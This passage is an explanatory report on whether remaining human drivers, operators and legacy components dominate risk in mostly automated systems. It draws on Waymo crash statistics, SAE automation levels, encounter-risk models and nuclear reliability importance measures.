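# Remaining human and legacy components as the main risk in mostly automated systems

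## What remains after automation, and what "dominant risk" can mean

Automation seldom takes over a whole system. Software now drives some taxis, flies airliners for most of a trip and sorts alerts on company networks, but people still drive the other cars, pilots still sit in the cockpit, and old computers still run beside new ones. A recurring claim is that once machines do most of the work, and do it well, the remaining people and old equipment account for most of the harm that still occurs.

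A crash in San Francisco fits the claim. On the evening of January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo robotaxi was stopped in traffic near Sixth and Harrison streets with another car stopped behind it. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that an SUV approaching at extreme speed hit the car behind, which then hit the robotaxi's rear bumper (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). A person in one of the other vehicles died, as did a dog. According to Shaban, a reporter at NBC Bay Area, this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Nobody blamed the Waymo, and prosecutors charged the SUV's driver with felony vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded not guilty, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter in Connection to Fatal Collision* (2025).

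The case fits badly in one respect, because San Francisco's traffic is nowhere near mostly automated. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, against about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo therefore contributed about 0.02% to the automated share (the fraction of vehicles, tasks or decisions that automation handles). By June 2026 Waymo reported a total of about 271 million miles across five metropolitan areas, but people still do nearly all the driving. The crash therefore illustrates what might happen on a mostly automated road, but it can't be used to estimate how often such crashes would happen there.

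### Three kinds of remainder

An automated system may still contain people and old components that the automation does not cover, and it may share its space with people and machines outside the system.

Designers keep people in an automated system to supervise the machine, take over from it or help it when it runs into problems. The Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver for this purpose, but her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Shaban reports that the National Transportation Safety Board cited her failure to watch the road but also faulted Uber for lacking adequate ways to deal with "automation complacency", the decline in attention among people monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in 1983 that automating most of a job makes the part left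 to people harder.

A supervisor can also cause harm directly. In January 2026, a safety driver for May Mobility, an automated-vehicle operator, fell asleep in Atlanta with his hand on the steering wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). People can remain part of the system even when the driver's seat is empty, since Waymo has staff who assist its cars remotely.

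The people outside are the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They are residual actors, which are people or organisations that still act without automation in a system where machines do most of the work. Unlike a safety driver, they cannot be trained, instructed or dismissed by the automation's designer. Machines can also be outside the designer's control. Teoh and colleagues excluded several incidents as too trivial to count as crashes, including one in which the arm of a parking gate struck a driverless car. Some residual actors are also holdouts, meaning that they do not follow the rules or safety measures that most others have adopted, such as a driver who speeds through a city. AI systems and their developers can be holdouts too, such as a company that releases a model without the safeguards its competitors use.

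Legacy components are old equipment, software or accounts that the newer automated protection does not cover. They are common in computer networks. Clear examples are rarer on roads, but a crash in October 2025, which Understanding AI reconstructed from Waymo's report, comes close. Waymo had begun testing its cars on freeways but had not yet extended the capability to its whole fleet. On a rainy Saturday morning, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue and stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles steered around it over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV coming off the ramp tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet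 onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain. The Waymo was not old, but like a computer that has missed an update, it lacked a capability that already existed.

The kinds overlap. A person driving a twenty-year-old car with no automatic emergency braking is a residual actor in a legacy machine, and a safety programme might sensibly target either the driver or the car.

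### Partial and full automation: the SAE driving levels

How much of the remainder is inside the system depends on the degree of automation. For cars, the usual measure is J3016, a scale from the engineering association SAE International. Its six levels differ in who performs which part of the driving. The text also appears as an international specification, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

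At Level 0, a person does all the driving. The car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency, but SAE does not count momentary help as driving automation. Level 1, driver assistance, includes adaptive cruise control, which controls the car's speed and distance from the car ahead. Level 2, partial automation, includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. SAE holds the person in the seat responsible at these lower levels, telling them in the chart printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

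From Level 3 upward, the machine does all the driving while engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, conditional automation, a person must still sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. At Level 4, high automation, the system drives without human supervision within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city in certain weather. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and "driverless vehicle" here means a Level 4 vehicle with no human driver on board. Level 5 would remove the conditions, but no Level 5 vehicle existed as of July 2026, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh works.

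SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the scale, calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a key distinction because up to Level 2 the person still does part of the driving. For the question of what remains, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters at least as much, because it changes who deals with trouble. When a Level 3 system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, the person in the seat is the fallback, and if that person does not respond, the car may only stop in its lane. A Level 4 system has to bring itself to a reasonably safe state, even after a complete loss of power. Level 4 therefore no longer requires a person in the driver's seat, and what remains is mostly outside the car.

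SAE assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 on a side street. The level depends on the role the design expects of a person, not on what the person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. This makes the definitions clear but is a poor guide to what causes crashes. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A resulting crash counts as a human lapse under the driver's assigned role, but the design also partly caused it.

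### Four meanings of "dominant"

The dominant risk is the largest contributor to expected harm. That sounds exact, but "largest" can mean at least four things.

"Dominant risk" can mean the largest share of harm. By this measure, human drivers are the dominant risk on today's roads. Teoh and colleagues compared 900,509 crash involvements of human drivers with 64 of driverless Waymos, counting only Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The difference is mostly because humans do far more of the driving.

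"Dominant risk" can also mean the highest rate of harm per unit of activity, which adjusts for the amount of driving. Human drivers had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo. Human drivers are still worse by this measure, but by a factor of about three instead of fourteen thousand.

A type of crash can make up a larger share of one group's crashes than another's and still happen less often per mile, as in the San Francisco case. Being struck from behind accounted for 13 of Waymo's 64 involvements in two-vehicle crashes, or 20%, compared with 11% for human drivers. Yet it happened to Waymos less often per mile, at 0.26 times per million miles compared with 0.43 for human drivers, though with so few crashes the difference could just about be chance. Anyone who looked only at the mix of crashes might conclude that driverless cars attract rear-end collisions.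 Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix for several robotaxi companies and cautions that such a comparison cannot establish who crashes more.

A third meaning of "dominant risk" is the party most often at fault. Researchers usually use crash reports to judge which party was the primary contributor, the one whose action did most to cause the crash. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the primary contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. Waymo itself wrote the reports, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgment, or all three had to settle it in discussion. Fault is sometimes clear, as when a driver in Denver hit a Waymo from behind in August 2026 and was cited for following too closely. By Waymo's account, its car was yielding to a pedestrian, as reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police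 say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). The San Francisco case is less settled. The man charged was driving a Tesla and says that it accelerated on its own, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Driver Charged with Manslaughter in Deadly SF Crash* (2025). If he is right, the cause was a fault in the Tesla rather than human error.

Finally, the dominant risk can be the one whose repair would prevent the most harm. This is the hardest to measure, because it requires estimating how many crashes a repair would prevent, which depends on which repairs are available and how well they work. This risk may also lie with someone other than the party at fault. In the freeway crash, an investigator looking at the collision itself would start with the two people whose vehicles touched. But the obvious repair was for Waymo to correct its car's route, which would have kept the car off the freeway.

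An invented town shows how much the four can differ. Each year, driverless cars cover 80 million miles, human drivers cover 20 million, and a few old shuttles, whose maker no longer updates their software, cover 1 million. The town has 100 injury crashes a year. A human driver rear-ends a driverless car in 60 of them, and two human drivers collide in 4. A driverless car hits a pedestrian through its own error in 20. An old shuttle brakes too late and hits a driverless car in the remaining 16. Forty-five of the 60 rear-end crashes happen at one junction, where an old traffic light changes so quickly that drivers behind a car that obeys it have no time to react. The last column of the table assumes the best available repair for each: a software update for the driverless cars, stricter policing of human drivers, scrapping the shuttles and retiming the light.

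| | Crashes involving it | Crashes per million miles | Primary contributor | Crashes its repair would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | **96** | 1.2 | 20 | 15 |
| Human drivers | 64 | 3.2 | **64** | 10 |
| Old shuttles | 16 | **16** | 16 | 16 |
| Traffic light | n/a | n/a | 0 | **45** |

The driverless cars are the dominant risk by share of harm. They are in almost every crash, largely because they make up about four fifths of the traffic. The shuttles are the dominant risk by rate, the human drivers by fault, and a traffic light by harm avoided, though it would not appear in any fault statistics. All four answers are valid. A passenger choosing a ride has reason to care about the rate, and an insurer about fault. A town council with money for one project should look at harm avoided, in the last column.

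### Why the question matters for AI

Most systems will contain both old and new components for a long time. The average light vehicle in the United States was 12.8 years old in 2025, and owners scrap about 4.5% of the 289 million in use each year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Even if every new car from tomorrow were driverless, half of today's cars would still be on the road 15 years later at that rate, ignoring that older cars are scrapped sooner.

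AI systems are entering similar mixtures of old and new components. A software agent that pays a firm's invoices has to deal with clerks, customers, old accounting programs, and other firms' agents built to different standards, and no one can change all of these at once. If the remaining human and legacy components are the dominant risk in the sense that addressing them would avoid the most harm, it makes sense to replace the old parts or to build AI that stays safe around careless and uncooperative people and systems. If they are dominant only in the sense that they are most often at fault, the same money may do more good if spent on the automation. Developers have a stake in which measure people use. Waymo has said that human drivers in other cars were at fault in nearly all of its injury crashes, which can be true even if some of the cheapest safety improvements would be to Waymo's own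 software.

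## How risk shifts to the part that is not automated

People can come to account for most of the harm in a system without becoming more dangerous, because the machines around them improve. A short calculation shows this. It also shows when machines overtake people as the main source of harm, and under what conditions a half-finished transition to automation is worse than either its start or its end.

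### The human share of harm

Let p be the automated share, measured here in miles driven. Let h be the harm that people cause per mile and a the harm that machines cause per mile. The average mile then carries a harm of (1 − p)h + pa, and people's share of that harm is

(1 − p)h / ((1 − p)h + pa)

Suppose that machines drive half the miles and cause 0.5 units of harm per mile, while people cause 1. Average harm is then 0.75 per mile, and people cause 67% of the total. Ten years later, machines drive 90% of the miles and cause only 0.02 units of harm per mile, while people drive as safely as before. Average harm has fallen to 0.118 per mile, but people now cause 85% of the total. The human share of harm can therefore rise even as the roads become about six times safer.

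In this example, the machines' improvement raised people's share of the harm, while the growing number of machines lowered it. Dividing people's harm by machines' harm gives (h/a) × ((1 − p)/p), which separates the two effects. The first factor is the safety gap, and the second is the ratio of human miles to machine miles. The gap grew from 2 to 50, which more than offset the fall in the ratio of miles from 1 to one ninth. If the machines' harm rate had stayed at 0.5, people would have caused only 18% of the harm at 90% automation.

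People cause more of the harm than machines until p reaches h/(h + a). If h is about three times a, as Teoh and colleagues measured for crash involvements, machines start to cause more once they drive about 76% of the miles. If h is twenty times a, this happens at about 95%. At 99% automation, machines would have to be more than 99 times safer than people for people to cause most of the harm. The claim that people cause the largest share of harm therefore gets harder to defend as automation nears completion, unless the machines keep getting safer. The same holds for legacy components if h stands for the harm done by old equipment.

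Drunk driving is a real example of a widening gap. Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, estimated that legally drunk drivers are 13 times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash. *Technological improvement and the externality to drunk-driving* repeated the estimate with later data and found the relative risk about 50% higher in 2000–2009 than in 1983–1993, after many improvements to cars and roads. Those improvements may have helped sober drivers more than drunk ones, but the ratio alone can't show this because it would also rise if drunk drivers had become more dangerous.

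### Harm that arises in encounters

The share formula assigns each piece of harm to one party, but many crashes take two. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, therefore start from encounters. If vehicles meet at random, both are human-driven with probability (1 − p)² and both are automated with probability p². The remaining encounters, with probability 2p(1 − p), are mixed. Writing r_HH, r_HA and r_AA for the risk in a human-human, mixed and machine-machine encounter, the average risk per encounter is

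R(p) = (1 − p)² r_HH + 2p(1 − p) r_HA + p² r_AA

This example uses the invented values r_HH = 1, r_HA = 0.5 and r_AA = 0.05. Compared with an encounter between two people, the risk is half as high when a person meets a machine and 5% as high when two machines meet.

| Automated share | Human-human | Mixed | Machine-machine | Total risk | Part involving a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
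| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.51 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 71% |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 17% |

At 90% automation, only 19% of encounters involve a human, but those encounters account for 71% of the risk. Nearly all of that comes from mixed encounters, because two human drivers rarely meet. Just above 95%, machine-machine encounters account for most of the risk, even though each one is twenty times safer than an encounter between two human drivers. The last column measures human involvement rather than fault, so it includes mixed crashes that the machine may have caused.

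Crashes between driverless cars and human drivers can also become more common while the roads get safer overall. In this example, as automation rises from 10% to 50%, the risk from these mixed encounters nearly triples, from 0.09 to 0.25, while total risk falls from 0.90 to 0.51. Someone who tracked only mixed crashes would miss the overall decline. Di and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of their model, where mixed crashes peaked near an even split of driverless and human-driven cars while the total kept falling.

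The share formula is a special case of the encounter formula. If the risk of a mixed encounter lies exactly halfway between the other two, the squared terms cancel and R(p) reduces to (1 − p) r_HH + p r_AA. The example's value of 0.5 is close to the halfway value of 0.525, so the total falls almost in a straight line.

### When the middle is the most dangerous

Whether risk peaks partway through the transition depends on what the first and last replacements do. When nearly everyone is human, putting in a machine mostly turns human-human encounters into mixed ones, so risk rises at first only if r_HA is greater than r_HH. When nearly everything is automated, replacing one of the last people mostly turns mixed encounters into machine-machine ones, so risk falls at the end only if r_HA is greater than r_AA. A peak in between needs both, which means that mixed encounters must be worse than both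 other kinds. Setting the slope of R(p) to zero then gives its position:

p* = (r_HA − r_HH) / (2r_HA − r_HH − r_AA)

If mixed encounters are 20% riskier than human-human ones and the other values stay the same, risk peaks at 15% automation, only 3% above its starting level. If they are twice as risky, it peaks at 34% automation, 34% above its starting level. Because the curve is a parabola, risk in the second case returns to its starting level only at 68% automation.

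Risk peaks when exactly half of traffic is automated only if two machines are as dangerous to each other as two people are. If two machines are less dangerous to each other, the peak comes earlier, however dangerous mixed encounters are. The popular claim that half-automated traffic is the most dangerous also requires mixed encounters to be more dangerous than those between two people.

### Who meets whom, and how they behave

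The encounter formula holds only if vehicles meet at random. Robotaxis work in a few cities, so they meet each other far more often than they would if they were spread evenly through national traffic. Encounters are even less random when an attacker searches a network for its weakest computer, because he chooses his targets.

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, describe how cars mix in a lane using the automated share, p, and a clustering intensity, O. O is 0 when each car's type is independent of the type of the car ahead, and 1 when the two types have separated completely. The proportion of neighbouring pairs with one car of each type is 2p(1 − p)(1 − O). Negative values of O mean that the types tend to alternate, but at 90% automation O cannot go below −0.11 because there are too few human-driven cars to place between the automated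 ones.

Clustering matters more the further the mixed risk is from the halfway value. In the table's example at 90% automation, raising O from 0 to 0.5 only changes the total from 0.141 to 0.143. If mixed encounters are twice as risky as human ones, the same change at 34% automation lowers the total from 1.34 to 1.01, which almost removes the excess. Separating human and automated traffic therefore helps most when mixed encounters are especially risky.

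Random mixing also let Levitt and Porter measure how much riskier drunk drivers are than sober ones without knowing how many drunk drivers were on the road. The numbers of drunk-drunk, drunk-sober and sober-sober crashes all depend on the proportion of drivers who are drunk. But if you square the number of drunk-sober crashes and divide by the product of the other two, that proportion cancels, and the result depends only on the two groups' relative risk. The result is 4 if the groups are equally dangerous and about 15 if one is thirteen times as dangerous as the other. The same calculation could compare human drivers with driverless cars once there have been enough crashes between two driverless cars.

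The way one car follows another may not predict how a long line of cars will behave, because effects can build up along the line. Lyu and colleagues fitted a standard car-following model to more than ten million short recordings of one vehicle behind another, then simulated traffic with different shares of automated cars and degrees of clustering among them. In most conditions, automated followers were more prone than human ones to amplify slow changes in the speed of the car ahead. When several automated cars followed one another, this amplification built up and produced waves of slow traffic that moved backward along the road. The researchers studied traffic flow, not crashes.

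The risks also have to stay fixed as p changes, and there are good reasons to think they don't. In Di and colleagues' model, a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers then decide how careful to be. Both weigh the cost of precaution against the losses from crashes. As the automated share grows to about 70%, the manufacturer installs better sensors and drivers take less care around its cars because the cars will compensate. Economists call this moral hazard. Beyond 70%, the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and drivers become a little more careful again. The crash rate falls throughout, but by less than it would if drivers stayed as careful.

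In their model, separate lanes remove mixed encounters, but the manufacturer no longer has to guard against human drivers, so it buys cheaper sensors. Below about 60% automation, separate lanes produced more crashes in total than shared ones, although the model's measure of total social cost still improved. Di and colleagues chose the cost functions partly to give the model a single solution, so the percentages are illustrative. The mechanism is still plausible, and it can invalidate a calculation that treats r_AA as a constant.

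Experiments with real drivers have had mixed results. *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023) describes a simulator study in which 95 people had to judge gaps in traffic at a T-junction. The gaps they accepted depended on whether they could recognise the automated cars and on how those cars drove. In a field experiment with nine drivers, by contrast, people who followed an automated car drove more smoothly and had a lower estimated crash risk than people who followed a human. Nine drivers are too few to settle much, but human drivers' crash risk may fall as well as rise when they share the road with automated cars.

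### Weakest link or backup

In a cockpit or a control room, people and machines work on the same task, and the risk depends on how their failures combine. Reliability engineers have several measures of how much one component matters to the whole system, which they apply to human tasks as well as to pumps and valves.

Birnbaum's measure of a component's importance is the probability that the system fails if the component has failed, minus the probability that it fails if the component works. Rausand explains in *Component Importance* that this equals the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where this component decides the outcome. The measure therefore depends on the component's position and on the other components, but not on the component's own reliability.

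To calculate the Fussell-Vesely measure, engineers first list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that bring the system down. A component's measure is the probability that at least one combination containing it has occurred, given that the system has failed. This is close to defining dominant risk as "share of harm", and *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) calls Fussell-Vesely the most commonly used measure of this kind.

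*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, introduced two further measures. Both compare the present risk with a hypothetical one, usually as a ratio. Risk reduction worth uses the risk if the component never failed, and helps to decide what to improve. Risk achievement worth uses the risk if the component had certainly failed, and helps to decide what to maintain.

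Suppose a person fails once in 100 times and a machine fails once in 10,000, independently of each other. In what engineers call a series arrangement, either failure causes an accident. For example, a machine may correctly fly a plane to a destination that a person typed in wrongly. At these failure rates, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 1.01%.

Alternatively, one part may back up the other, so that an accident requires both to fail. The probability of an accident is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates this arrangement in its glossary with a skydiver who carries a main and a reserve parachute.

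| | Person, either failure is enough | Machine, either failure is enough | Person, both must fail | Machine, both must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 99% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Risk reduction worth | 101 | 1.01 | no finite value | no finite value |
| Risk achievement worth | 99 | 99 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the series arrangement, the person accounts for about 99% of the risk. Replacing the person with a component that never fails would make accidents about a hundred times rarer, while making the machine perfect would prevent only one accident in a hundred. Birnbaum's measure is almost the same for both, because preventing one more failure per million operations reduces accidents by nearly the same amount in either component, but the person fails far more often.

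In the backup arrangement, investigators would find human error in every accident report, even though the person caught 99 of every 100 machine failures. Those 99 cases produced no accident and so no report. Removing the person would raise the risk of an accident a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000.

"Taking away" the person means different things in the two arrangements. In the series arrangement, someone or something still has to enter the destination. Failure is certain if the job is left undone, which is why the person's risk achievement worth is 99 there. Removing the person lowers the risk only if something more reliable takes over the job, and a second machine as good as the first would cut the risk about fiftyfold. In the backup arrangement, the plane can fly without the person, so a company can remove the backup without replacing it and see no difference until the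 machine fails.

According to a set of Nuclear Regulatory Commission training slides, people may be the predominant source of risk in a number of safety-critical applications. Reactor risk studies seem to support this. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* reports that in some of them, a single human action was involved in as much as 40% of the estimated frequency of core damage.

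However, many of these actions are backups. In "feed and bleed", operators cool a reactor by pumping in water and letting the heated water out through relief valves, typically when the usual way of removing heat is unavailable. The same review found that failures to start feed and bleed contribute 1–10% of core damage frequency, with an average of 4%. If a backup's failures contribute a share f of the risk and it fails with probability q, removing the backup multiplies the risk by 1 − f + f/q. With f at 4% and a made-up q of 1 in 100, core damage would be about five times as frequent without the operators. A large human share of the risk in such a study is therefore little evidence of whether the plant would be safer without people.

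For this reason, when a plant's owner wants to change what operators do, such as by having them perform an action that used to be automatic, the regulator, the NRC, calculates both the Fussell-Vesely measure and the risk achievement worth of the human action. It sets the probability of human failure to 1, so the result does not depend on an optimistic guess about the operators. It then reviews training, procedures and controls in more detail for riskier actions. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, report that critics find the method too conservative. They also warn that it may miss actions that are critical to safety but score low, such as returning a valve to its normal position after maintenance.

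The distinction between weakest links and backups also helps to explain how dangerous an encounter between a human driver and a machine should be. If either driver's error is enough to cause a crash, and errors are rare, the risk of this mixed encounter is halfway between the human-human and machine-machine risks. If a crash requires both to err, because each can usually avoid the other's mistakes, the mixed risk is the square root of the product of the other two. For example, if the human-human risk is 1 and the machine-machine risk is 0.05, the mixed risk is 0.525 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second. In both cases, a mixed encounter is no more dangerous than one between two people. Risk therefore can't peak in the middle of the transition if people and machines keep their usual error rates. A peak requires a new problem in how they interact, such as people misreading what the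 machine is about to do.

All of these calculations assume that failures are independent. Rausand notes that the usual formula for Birnbaum's measure does not hold when failures are dependent, as with a common-cause failure, where one fault disables many components at once. Dependence hardly matters for the series arrangement, because the accident probability stays between 1% and 1.01% however the two failures are related. With the backup, the accident probability can be anything from zero to one in 10,000.

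A person who watches a reliable machine is unlikely to be an independent backup. Park and colleagues point out that when automation fails, operators have to understand what it has been doing and then correct the problem by hand, with less awareness of the situation than if they had been in control all along. Suppose the machine fails once in 10,000 times, and the person fails once in 100 times overall but half the time when the machine has just failed. Both would then fail once in 20,000 times, which is fifty times as often as if their failures were independent. Removing the person would only double that risk.

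## Crashes between driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's record is the best test so far of how driverless cars fare among human drivers, because the company publishes its driverless mileage and a federal order requires it to report its crashes. Other American operators release little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do, but the improvement is uneven. They hardly ever run into the car ahead, but people still rear-end them fairly often.

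### Crash rates in four cities

A raw count of crash reports makes driverless cars look far worse than they are. Until June 2025, the NHTSA order required operators to report any physical contact, however slight, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the operators' reports and kept only the crashes that a human driver would probably have reported.

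The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those with a person driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always answered yes when an airbag had deployed, but usually did not when someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups.

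Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. This gives the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75% below).

The method depends on the researchers' judgment, but the reports allow a partial check. They mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes". If the police did record 16% of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers set aside, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

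The gap differs a good deal between cities.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

In Austin, Waymo had 2 crashes and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, which is too few to conclude much. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was only half as large as in Phoenix. Part of the difference may come from the human figures used for comparison. The San Francisco figure covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city proper. Arizona's reporting threshold is $300 in damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human count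 for Phoenix includes more minor crashes.

Nearly every car that a Waymo meets has a human driver, so Waymo's rate of two-vehicle crashes, 36% of the human rate, is a rough measure of the mixed risk in the encounter model. That rate is far too low to produce a peak in the middle of the transition. But the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

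### Hitting and being hit

Rear-end crashes roughly separate a car's own errors from those of the driver behind it. In a two-vehicle rear-end crash between human drivers, one strikes and the other is struck, so both happen at the same rate, 0.43 times per million miles. In 50 million miles, Waymos struck another car from behind twice, a rate 91% lower than the human rate. Other vehicles struck Waymos from behind 13 times, a rate only 40% lower, with a confidence interval from 65% lower to 3% higher.

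Jang reached a similar result without using mileage, so the analysis could include every operator that reports to NHTSA. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses how often other drivers hit a type of car to estimate how much that type is on the road. Jang divided the number of rear-end crashes in which an automated car struck another vehicle by the number in which it was struck. Among crashes that caused a definite injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.121, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Automated cars therefore struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Without the largest operator, the ratio for automated cars is 0.143, but the interval widens to between 0 and 0.45.

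The stand-in works only if the way driverless cars drive doesn't make them more likely to be hit from behind. If they brake abruptly and other drivers hit them more often as a result, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang looked for signs of this and found that automated cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This does little to rule out the problem, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

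Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles through June 2026, more than five times as many. Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the injury crashes for several crash types. The totals in the last row follow from Waymo's published difference of 841 crashes.

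| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers would, but their share is larger because other injury crashes fell by a larger proportion.

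The rear-end row combines crashes in which the Waymo struck someone with crashes in which someone struck the Waymo. Roughly half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, would have involved the human driver striking the car ahead. If Waymos do this 91% less often, they struck the car ahead in about 8 of their 88 rear-end crashes, and other drivers struck them in the remaining 80, only about 5% fewer than the 85 expected. For crashes that set off an airbag, where the rear-end total fell by 41%, people hit Waymos slightly more often than they hit each other, by the same calculation.

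This is probably too harsh on Waymo. The two roles are hard to separate in pile-ups. Waymo must also report every alleged injury, while its figure for human drivers comes from police reports, scaled up by a national estimate of how many injuries go unreported. A sore neck after a gentle bump is therefore more likely to end up in Waymo's count. Still, the 40% reduction in the earlier study, whose interval already included zero, now looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

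The result is quite different at intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. If one driver's error causes a typical intersection collision, human drivers would have been the innocent party in about half of the expected crashes, or 202. Even if other people caused all 15 Waymo crashes, Waymos avoided about 93% of the crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. Jang's comparison of crash types is consistent with this. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones.

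Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the test itself, on crashes with known outcomes, but the difference between the two roles is consistent with the record from real driving.

Automation therefore removes most of a car's own errors but can make up for only some of other people's, depending heavily on where the other person is. A Waymo can brake for a driver who runs a red light ahead of it, but it can do very little when it is waiting at a light and a car approaches too fast from behind.

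Rear-end crashes are usually among the milder kinds. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) found that single-vehicle crashes, head-on crashes and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. The researchers, all Waymo employees, warn that good performance in minor crashes may not carry over to severe ones. If Waymo's reductions in the deadlier types hold up, rear-end crashes will account for a smaller share of its serious harm than of its crashes. Rear-end crashes can still be fatal. In the San Francisco crash of January 2025, the chain of impacts ended at a Waymo's rear bumper. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle, and the rider died in hospital.

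### The serious crashes, case by case

Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 to see who did what, which rates by crash type do not show. Each crash injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

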